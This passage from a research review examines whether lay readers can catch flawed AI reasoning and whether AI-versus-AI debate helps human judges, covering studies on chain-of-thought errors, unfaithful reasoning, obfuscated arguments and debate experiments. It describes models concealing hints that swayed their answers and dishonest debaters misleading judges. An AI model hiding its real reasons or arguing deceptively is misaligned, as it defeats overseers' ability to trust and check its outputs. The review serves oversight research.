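People caught many more errors when they were likely to dislike the verdict, but they also flagged more clean chains, by a similar margin. They flagged contradictory chains more often than clean ones by 51 percentage points for the favoured verdicts and 55 for the others. For chains with omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points. Disliking a verdict therefore seems to have made people quicker to object without making them much better at telling sound reasoning from unsound. Some of the 27% who objected to a clean chain with an unpopular verdict may have had a reasonable objection, because an argument for a conclusion that most people reject presumably contains a premise that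 they reject too.

So an objection is more informative when it comes from someone who likes the conclusion. When people favoured the verdict, they flagged contradictory chains about 14 times as often as clean ones, compared with only three times as often when the verdict was the opposite one. The first ratio is very rough, because the 4% represents only a handful of people.

Experts also struggle with bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of long solutions and arguments in which experts have identified the errors. The collection includes a model's explanations of why some code does or doesn't work. A second programmer identified the same flaw as the first in about 60% of cases when the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, but in 26% when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Programmers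 may also disagree more about what counts as a flaw when the conclusion is right, so the drop probably overstates how much they missed.

### Sounding certain

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding hedging words such as "possibly" and "seems", or confident ones such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants flagged 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Reported trust averaged 2.70 for both neutral and confident chains.

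These rates average about 46%, compared with about 58% for flawed chains alone, so they apparently include clean chains too. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. Still, the effect was strongest for omissions, which people already found hardest to detect. The models studied also used words of certainty more often than hedges.

Readers who failed to flag an error in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as readers who saw reasoning without errors (3.12 versus 3.23). Those who did flag the error rated their trust at 1.99. People often missed errors, but apparently adjusted their trust sensibly when they noticed one.

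### How often reasoning must be flawed for flags to help

A lay reader's flags would beat assuming that all reasoning is sound only if the share of sound chains is below the break-even point given earlier, *d*/(*d* + *f*). At these rates, that point is about 72% when the errors are omissions, about 82% when they are contradictions, and about 81% when they are invented details.

To see which errors real models make, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the chains of reasoning that six models produced on 200 scenarios. Omissions were the most common error for all six, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper gives these figures as shares of chains, but they are more likely shares of errors, because a smaller check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains.

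Suppose that 77% of chains are sound, 60% of the flawed ones contain an omission, and the rest are split equally between the other two error types. Lay readers would then flag about 51% of flawed chains. The break-even point would be just under 77% sound chains, so the readers' flags would correct about as many judgments as they spoiled.

The true error rate may be even lower than 23%. With the same labelling instructions, a model flagged 20% of chains that people had verified as clean. However, human annotators agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of the real chains. If the true rate is lower, treating lay flags as final would do harm, though the flags could still help choose which chains an expert should read.

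These rates may not apply equally elsewhere. Nobody can look up the answer to a moral question, and most people have opinions about it before they read the argument. Someone reading about tax law would have fewer opinions but also less knowledge. Each participant judged only one chain, so the experiment cannot show whether people improve with practice or some are consistently good at this.

Participants also knew from the question that there might be an error. In ordinary use, nobody asks people to look for errors, and some may not read the reasoning at all. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a project to build a tool for finding faulty steps, eight of nine users said they reviewed reasoning sometimes or often. But the researchers had chosen these users for their extensive experience with reasoning models.

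### Using the reasoning to judge the answer

Park and colleagues asked participants to find faults in the reasoning, but people usually care more about the answer and read the reasoning to decide whether to accept it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this use of reasoning in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates recruited online mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were not complete laypeople, since they had some background in the subjects, but the researchers expected few of them to be able to solve the problems.

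Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The share of wrong answers that participants rejected can be calculated from the other figures the researchers published.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
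|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The full reasoning helped people accept right answers but not reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning is persuasive without being informative, and that only the arguments for and against really improved people's judgment. Their figures don't quite support this. Overall accuracy was the same with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against, and each percentage in the middle columns is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance.

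Accepting more right answers also helps an overseer by reducing false alarms, which fell from 39% to 24% with the full reasoning. Even so, the break-even point rose only from about 54% to 65%.

Reasoning can also persuade people to set aside something they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI lacked one crucial piece of information, a measure of personality fit. Participants' final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning.

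The increase of four points is modest, but the AI's reasoning made people more likely to agree even after the researchers had told them what was missing from it. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, so people may have responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

### What experts see in the same answers

If laypeople miss what an argument leaves out, experts should have their biggest advantage where completeness matters. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared how doctors and laypeople rated medical advice from AI. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 questions from an online forum. Five doctors and ten laypeople, mostly in their twenties, rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

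The doctors saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and how well it conveyed urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors considered those answers more accurate and complete.

The doctors rated the answers for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated them for trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the laypeople missed faults that the doctors caught, since a layperson could notice that an answer was incomplete and still find it clear. The doctors also found invented facts in fewer than 1% of any model's answers, so there were few gross errors for anyone to catch. The comparison does show that lay ratings of trust and clarity, which developers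 might collect from users, would not have revealed differences that doctors considered important.

Doctors have found many more problems in other medical answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated 888 answers from four chatbots and judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, the lowest rate, and 43.2% of Llama's, the highest. That leaves between 57% and 78% acceptable, which is below the 82% limit for contradictions and mostly below the 72% limit for omissions. If laypeople could spot problems in medical advice as well as Park and colleagues' participants spotted errors in moral reasoning, their flags would often be worth having.

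That assumption is generous because a reader needs some medical knowledge to notice that an answer fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction. The physicians also judged only 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe. If lay readers are looking only for unsafe answers, at least 87% of answers count as sound. Even if readers caught the unsafe ones as often as they catch contradictions, relying on their flags would be no better than accepting every answer.

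### The cost of an expert's judgment

A direct comparison needs answers whose errors experts have already identified, and producing these takes a lot of expert time. For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians independently review a GPT-4 answer to each of 319 exam questions. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, which suggests about 300 hours of work in total.

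For 97 of the questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or medical practice differed between Britain and the United States, so they marked these questions as unreliable. That left 222 usable questions, each requiring well over an hour of clinicians' time.

In another part of the collection, two or three experts checked every sentence of 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban for flaws, making more than 10,000 judgments in total. The experts disagreed about roughly one sentence in five, and the researchers excluded those sentences from their tests. Such disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure lay readers' accuracy, because some of their supposed false alarms would be objections that a reasonable expert shares.

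A single clinician also misses many errors. When Recchia and colleagues had other clinicians review the usable medical answers, they accepted 92% of the correct ones but caught only 44% of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 57.7%. By the break-even formula, their flags would help only if fewer than about 85% of answers were correct, which is only slightly above the 82% limit for laypeople looking for contradictions. But the tasks were very different. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose medical questions that were hard for GPT-4, and its wrong answers to those were probably harder to detect than an error planted by a simple rule.

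Newer models have overtaken single clinicians on this task. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested more models for the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best of them identified the same problem as the reviewing clinician in 80% of flawed answers, while the comparison clinicians did so in 34%.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

Besides checking whether an argument holds up, an overseer may want to know why the model gave its answer, for instance to find out whether it would answer another person differently. Written reasoning looks like a record of the model's reasons but, as noted earlier, it need not be one.

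In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of the reasoning influenced what came next. They had two models solve simple arithmetic problems, then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if removed. As a hint, they saw how the later sentence would begin after the removal.

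The 80 participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, more experience with AI and more time spent on a question made no difference. Pooling the answers helped only a little, as the most popular choice was right about 40% of the time. On Qwen-3, one of the two models, participants scored 21%, worse than guessing.

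One question shows why this was so difficult. In a problem about a man running 60-metre sprints, the later sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but a reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that also gives the length. Deleting that sentence did not change what the model wrote, presumably because its numbers were still in the original problem.

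The test can also miss a sentence that matters to the model, because deleting it may change nothing if the same information appears elsewhere. Readers who chose the sentence with the numbers had understood the argument well. The experiment therefore suggests that readers can understand an argument and still know very little about how the model produced it. It doesn't show that they are bad at judging whether reasoning is sound.

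Another way to study the problem is to influence a model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a statement that the user favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study with the same types of hint found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

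Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint. This matters because models trained on human approval tend to shift towards what the user already thinks. Suppose someone tells a model that the answer is probably B, and the model switches from C to B and gives a plausible argument from chemistry. The argument may contain no contradiction, invented detail or missing step, but it omits the reason for the switch, so someone who reads only the argument can't tell that the hint changed the answer. A person could find out by asking the same question in a new chat without mentioning B.

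Afolabi and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. They added a line to exam questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The three models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so about half the time. Patients rarely state their theories this bluntly, so an ordinary remark such as "I think it's just a migraine" probably has a smaller effect.

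The exact rates of acknowledgement are uncertain. In earlier work, Young used three automatic methods to assess the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Written reasoning can also be useful even when it is incomplete. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, readers could still learn from their reasoning about some of the influences that matter most.

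That helps only if the reader can see the reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the full reasoning. If the summary leaves out the sentence about the hint, someone who carefully reads everything on the screen could still miss it.

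## Does a debate between AIs help judges who cannot see the evidence?

People who read a single chain of reasoning often miss what it leaves out, but an opponent who knows the same facts could point out the omission. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to point out each other's omissions to a human judge.

In a debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, so one wins and the other loses. The debates take place during training. Afterwards a user needs only the opening answer, because a system that would lose any debate over a false answer should have learned not to give one.

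### Why honesty might win

Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's lies. A single adviser trained on human approval has no opponent to do this. But the incentive only helps if the debaters can recognize each other's lies, so they need to be about equally capable.

The proposal also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with everything already said, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a game in which two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge can't. Each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would continue above and below the rectangle.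 Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and revealing it settles the dispute. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they say that the claim has to be tested separately for each kind of question.

Finally, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, only the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing. Suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round and whether that last number is prime. A range up to a billion would take 30 rounds.

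Debate can work similarly on everyday questions. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would choose the wrong destination, so the debate should continue until neither side can add anything that could change the judge's mind.

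Irving and colleagues compare debate with a result in the theory of computation. Let *H* be the judge's verdict, which takes only a quick check. A single adviser can establish the answer to a question *q* if some statement *x* passes the check:

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1

In a debate with one reply, Alice wins if she has a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob says back:

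there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question the judge can settle. With a single adviser, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length and is believed to be much larger than NP. The researchers call this only an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the quick check wrong.

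### Arguments too large to check

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half contains the wrong count. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when a debater doesn't know where the error is. The researchers and their paid contractors debated physics questions with counterintuitive answers, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later claimed whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued, much like resetting a chat before asking the model about its earlier explanation.

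Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

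Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors by choosing some number *X* and arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this trick, because a proof that the test works looks so different from the dishonest argument. But they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

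A judge who checks ten random steps of a thousand-step argument has only a 1% chance of finding a single false step. Long arguments are also hard for laypeople to judge when they are sound. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only about 74% sure that they are all right, if the doubts are independent. An expert can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to prove it in steps that a layperson could check.

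Theorists have since tried to design debates in which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes such a debate, in which the debaters predict how a human would judge each step and a person judges only the few steps that the procedure selects. The number of human judgments can then stay fixed however complex the debaters' computations become.

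The length of the argument is still a problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a human could check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even if the version the AI uses is short. Debaters would then have to explore one path through the long version, which again allows a dishonest debater to hide the flaw. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has worked on a method for this problem called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then show that one of the estimates is wrong. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw so well that neither AI can find it. This guarantee holds only if small errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion, which rules out long arguments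 that fail if any single step is false.

### A story the judge cannot read

To test debate before AI systems surpassed people, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Their first experiment used programs in place of people. A program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit recognized it 59.4% of the time. When two other programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the judging program was right 88.9% of the time. In that version, the dishonest program had to commit to one false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

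The standard test with human judges uses the QuALITY stories, which the debaters can read and the judge can't. In Michael and colleagues' version, the debaters write their opening statements at the same time and then alternate. Each turn is limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 can be quotation. The software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. After each round, the judge can comment, ask questions and state a new probability.

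One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, but one debater had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The honest debater first quoted a passage in which the two Cubans have been arrested with a cache of arms and are blaming a "fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge, who had overlooked the arms in the honest debater's quotation, moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov. The honest debater found a line in which Pashkov gives his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". The judge moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how the framing worked.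 The honest debater then quoted lines in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and someone reports finding it there. The dishonest debater used the last turn to quote the arms sale, including the part where Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer, because the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and the opponent had not disputed it.

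Another judge faced the same question with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer and repeatedly cited the "disturbance" line. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest person might use for the other side. The consultant mentioned the arrest but not the accusation of framing or the planted invoice. The judge also asked for the story's first and last lines, which didn't help. After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that some evidence was missing. The consultant had quoted the line about Pashkov pocketing the invoice, but the judge couldn't tell why it mattered without the later passage. Michael and colleagues chose this example because the two outcomes contrasted, so the difference was presumably less clear in most pairs.

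### From no benefit to ten points

In the earliest experiments with these stories, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest some reasons. Parrish's judges could read the story for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. The debaters also had at most one chance to reply, so a lie in the final turn would go unanswered.

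Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges and let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultations with a person. The same 19 people, mostly from a university debate team, debated and judged, but nobody judged a story they had read as a debater. They saw the correct answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

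Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultations that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the available evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. These breakdowns are based on only about 25 mistakes in each format.

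Debate's advantage over consultation disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultations, which is not a meaningful difference. In the GPT-4 debate about Pashkov, both sides quoted the "disturbance" line turn after turn. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize, while its honest ones still left some doubt.

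In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AIs helped judges. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and another model that could not see the story chose the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

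| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 arguments (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Debate also beat consultancy in an early trial that used GPT-4 without choosing the best of 16 arguments, so that step cannot fully explain debate's advantage. The fixed number of rounds may have helped by preventing judges from stopping too soon.

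Khan's judges were closer to the public than a university debate team, but they weren't strictly laypeople. A recruitment platform supplied 30 fluent English speakers it had vetted for reasoning ability. They practised for a week on easier questions with the correct answers shown, then did a week-long trial without the answers. The researchers kept 21, dropping those who disagreed most with the others or explained their decisions badly. Before the main test, these 21 also took a course in calibration and judged seven batches of practice debates over five weeks. The result therefore comes from carefully selected people with a lot of practice, although none of them knew the stories.

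These judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. One possible explanation is that a capable opponent already asks the questions that matter. When both formats allowed questions, debate's advantage over consultancy was only just statistically significant.

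The judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. In the 65% of judgments where they were at least 75% sure after reading a debate, they were right 94% of the time. Pooling six judgments of the same question, and giving confident ones more weight, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling may have compensated for weak performances by the honest debater as well as mistakes by the judges.

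### Better persuaders

If persuasive skill helps liars most, debate will become less reliable as models improve. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models and different ways of selecting or revising their arguments. They rated each debater's persuasiveness with the Elo system from chess, in which the expected share of wins depends on the difference between two ratings:

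expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

When each model used the best of 16 arguments, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. Based on these ratings, GPT-4 Turbo would be expected to win about 76% of debates between them. Every debater argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so no model got a higher rating by defending the right answer more often than the others.

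Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The debaters got better at defending both answers, but improved more at defending the right one. With consultants, accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. A likely reason for the difference is that the right answer has more genuine evidence behind it, which a skilled honest debater can use to expose a skilled liar, while a consultant defending the wrong answer can leave it out.

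Most of this evidence comes from AI judges. In a smaller check by Khan and colleagues, human judges were less accurate with the weaker debaters, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, than with GPT-4 Turbo. But results for the two weaker models were very similar despite their very different ratings, which suggests that people and AI judges are not persuaded by the same things. The questions also differed from those in the main test. The human evidence therefore supports a difference between strong and weak debaters more than a steady trend across ratings.

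These experiments also don't show what would happen if developers trained models to win debates, as Irving and colleagues propose. Khan and colleagues only selected or revised arguments from existing models. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that getting competitive results from debate training may take much more human effort and computing power. Models trained this way might also find ways to mislead judges that debaters in the experiments never tried.

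### Debate or a straight answer

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people judged more accurately after a debate than after a single AI argued for an answer picked by coin toss. But they would probably have done better still by accepting GPT-4 Turbo's own answer. It was right about 92.5% of the time when it was given the whole story and asked the question directly, while people who judged a debate were right 88% of the time.

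By the break-even formula, a judge who picks the correct answer 88% of the time, whichever answer the model favoured, is more accurate than the model only if the model is right less than 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues wanted a method for cases in which nobody knows whether the model will answer honestly. They were not trying to beat an honest model that had read the story, and accuracy on ordinary questions is little help in predicting what happens when a model may be dishonest. For everyday use of a model that is usually right, their results would not justify replacing its answers with the verdicts of individual debate judges, but the more confident verdicts and the pooled ones might be worth using.

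### Missing facts and missing understanding

A judge who can't see the story lacks facts, but can understand them once a debater reveals them. The line about the planted invoice, for example, needs no explanation. This makes the test easier than judging a dispute about a subject like surgery, where a judge could read the decisive sentence and still not know what it implies.

The guarantee that quotations are genuine also matters, because without it, Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. In their tests, AI judges were less accurate without quotations and most accurate with quotations alone, since any free argument also gave the dishonest side room to mislead. Human judges seem to rely on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said that quotations were the main basis for their decisions. In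 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters could usually settle a dispute with a short passage. On average, a whole debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. A dispute about physics can require a long chain of inferences, with no single passage that contains the answer.

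Irving and colleagues anticipated a harder case, a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. In their example, Alice says that a lemma on page 1,729 is wrong, and Bob says that it follows from an earlier theorem. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one short inference, but the judge may still not know what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whichever side agrees with them, a tendency that debates about made-up stories can hardly test.

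Researchers at New York University later tried to create a gap in understanding by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output was correct. The judges could see the whole program, so they had all the facts about the question, but they lacked the skill to follow it. They could also search the web, but on average visited fewer than one site per session.

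The researchers ran two pilots with the same design. In each, five people judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies across four questions. The judges were not programmers, but they had experience judging from their work on Khan's experiments.

The first pilot used fairly easy programming problems and GPT-4 Turbo, which was so bad at defending wrong answers that there was little deception to detect. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder problems like those in job interviews. Claude refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed every such hint. They also gave the dishonest side a false record of the program's steps to base its case on. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder problems the honest side also made too many. The two sides also tended to differ in style or formatting, which could reveal the answer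 to someone who understood none of the code.

The pilots provide little evidence about debate because the judges did well even with a single consultant. Debate is supposed to protect people from an adviser who could otherwise fool them, so if the adviser can't fool them, an opponent has nothing to correct. Khan and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a model gives up whenever it has to defend the wrong answer. The judges would then be right every time, but their accuracy would not show how well they would do with a model that lies competently.

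The researchers dropped the project but did not count it as evidence against debate. They thought it might work with models that hadn't been trained to refuse such requests, or with more training in how to argue. They used models from 2024, and today's models are far better at programming, so mistakes by the honest side should be less of an obstacle. A new attempt would still first have to show that a consultant can mislead non-programmers about code when nobody contradicts it.

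## Does debate help laypeople who start with wrong beliefs?

In the experiments with hidden stories, nearly all the judges started close to 50%, with no strong opinion on questions such as why a fictional spy sells guns. But people who judge an AI's claims about vaccines or nuclear power often already have a belief, and it may be wrong.

This is a different difficulty from missing evidence, because supplying the evidence may not be enough. By Bayes's rule, a judge who reasons perfectly updates the odds that a claim is true as follows:

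odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose a debate produces evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A judge who started at even odds ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. A judge who gave the claim a 10% chance started at 1 to 9 and ends at 1 to 3, or 25%. If the claim is true, the second judge still gives the wrong verdict, despite having weighed the evidence correctly. Real judges may do worse if they also rate arguments more harshly when they dislike the conclusion, as Park and colleagues' readers seem to have done. In a debate about the real world, judges also rarely have quotations that they know to be genuine. They have to decide which side's facts to believe, and their existing beliefs are the obvious guide.

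To see what a debate does to beliefs, researchers can ask for a verdict before it and again afterwards. Some people change from wrong to right (a correction) and others from right to wrong (a corruption). Counted as shares of all judgments,

accuracy after = accuracy before + corrections − corruptions

A procedure that moves 20 people in 100 from a wrong belief to the right one, and 15 from right to wrong, has the same net effect as one that corrects five and misleads nobody. But under the first procedure, people change their minds almost regardless of which side is right.

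### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with opposing views of the pandemic. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific and kept 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

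The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Then, over three rounds, they read arguments from either two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or one copy on a side picked at random. After each round, they could ask questions or challenge what they had read. The models could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not look up the sources.

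| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |

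Rahman and colleagues published some of the figures in the last two columns, and the rest follow from their other results. In these figures, debate corrected no more errors than a single consultant did, and its whole advantage came from changing half as many right answers to wrong ones.

A lone consultant was very persuasive whether arguing for the truth or the falsehood. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 75% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth. When the consultant argued for the falsehood, judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 51% of sessions (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). In debates, where someone always answered the false side, only 15% of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up.

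Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount for mainstream judges (6.9 percentage points) and sceptics (7.0 points). Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, because they finished 15.2 points ahead of mainstream judges in consultancies. But consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points, which explains most of the rest of that gap. Sceptics in debates finished 4.7 points ahead of sceptics in consultancies. That difference was not statistically significant, and 2.7 points of it existed before anyone had read an argument.

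The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges. Many of the claims had little to do with the beliefs that defined the two groups. Someone's opinion of vaccines does not determine whether they think men develop more antibodies than women, or how long they think droplets from talking stay in the air. Being a sceptic is therefore a poor indicator of being wrong about the claim being judged.

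People's confidence in a wrong answer better predicts whether debate will correct them. Judges who were wrong but rated their confidence below 40 out of 100 switched to the right answer in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who rated it at 70 or more. With consultancy, the rates were 54% and 42%, and the differences between the two formats could be due to chance. Debate therefore worked least well on the confidently wrong judges, who most needed correcting, and there is no sign that it worked better on them than a single consultant did.

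The judges' confidence became more accurate with debate, where their Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231, and less accurate with consultancy, where it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, so the judges would have done better with that answer before the debates and, by a wider margin, after consultancy. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became more confident in their error, by 20.0% in consultancies and 9.9% in debates.

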